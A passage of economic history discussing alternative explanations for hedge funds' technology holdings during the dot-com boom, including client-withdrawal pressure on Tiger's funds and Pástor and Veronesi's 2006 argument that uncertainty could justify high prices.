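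The record fits that account, but other explanations are possible. Some managers may have believed in the technology companies and changed their minds in response to news. Others may have feared losing clients if they stayed out. Julian Robertson's Tiger funds avoided technology shares, and clients withdrew large sums. In March 2000, just as the boom was ending, Tiger announced that the funds were closing. A manager facing such withdrawals might buy overpriced shares to keep a fund open, even without expecting to sell them at a profit. The reports also omit short positions, which are bets that a price will fall, so a fund could have been less exposed to technology than it appeared.

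Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi made a more basic objection in 2006, arguing that great uncertainty about technology companies' future growth could have justified their high prices, because a small chance of enormous growth is worth a lot. If so, there may have been no bubble for the hedge funds to ride. We can't tell from the funds' trading records, because a manager who thinks a high price is justified and one who hopes to resell at a higher price both hold the share.
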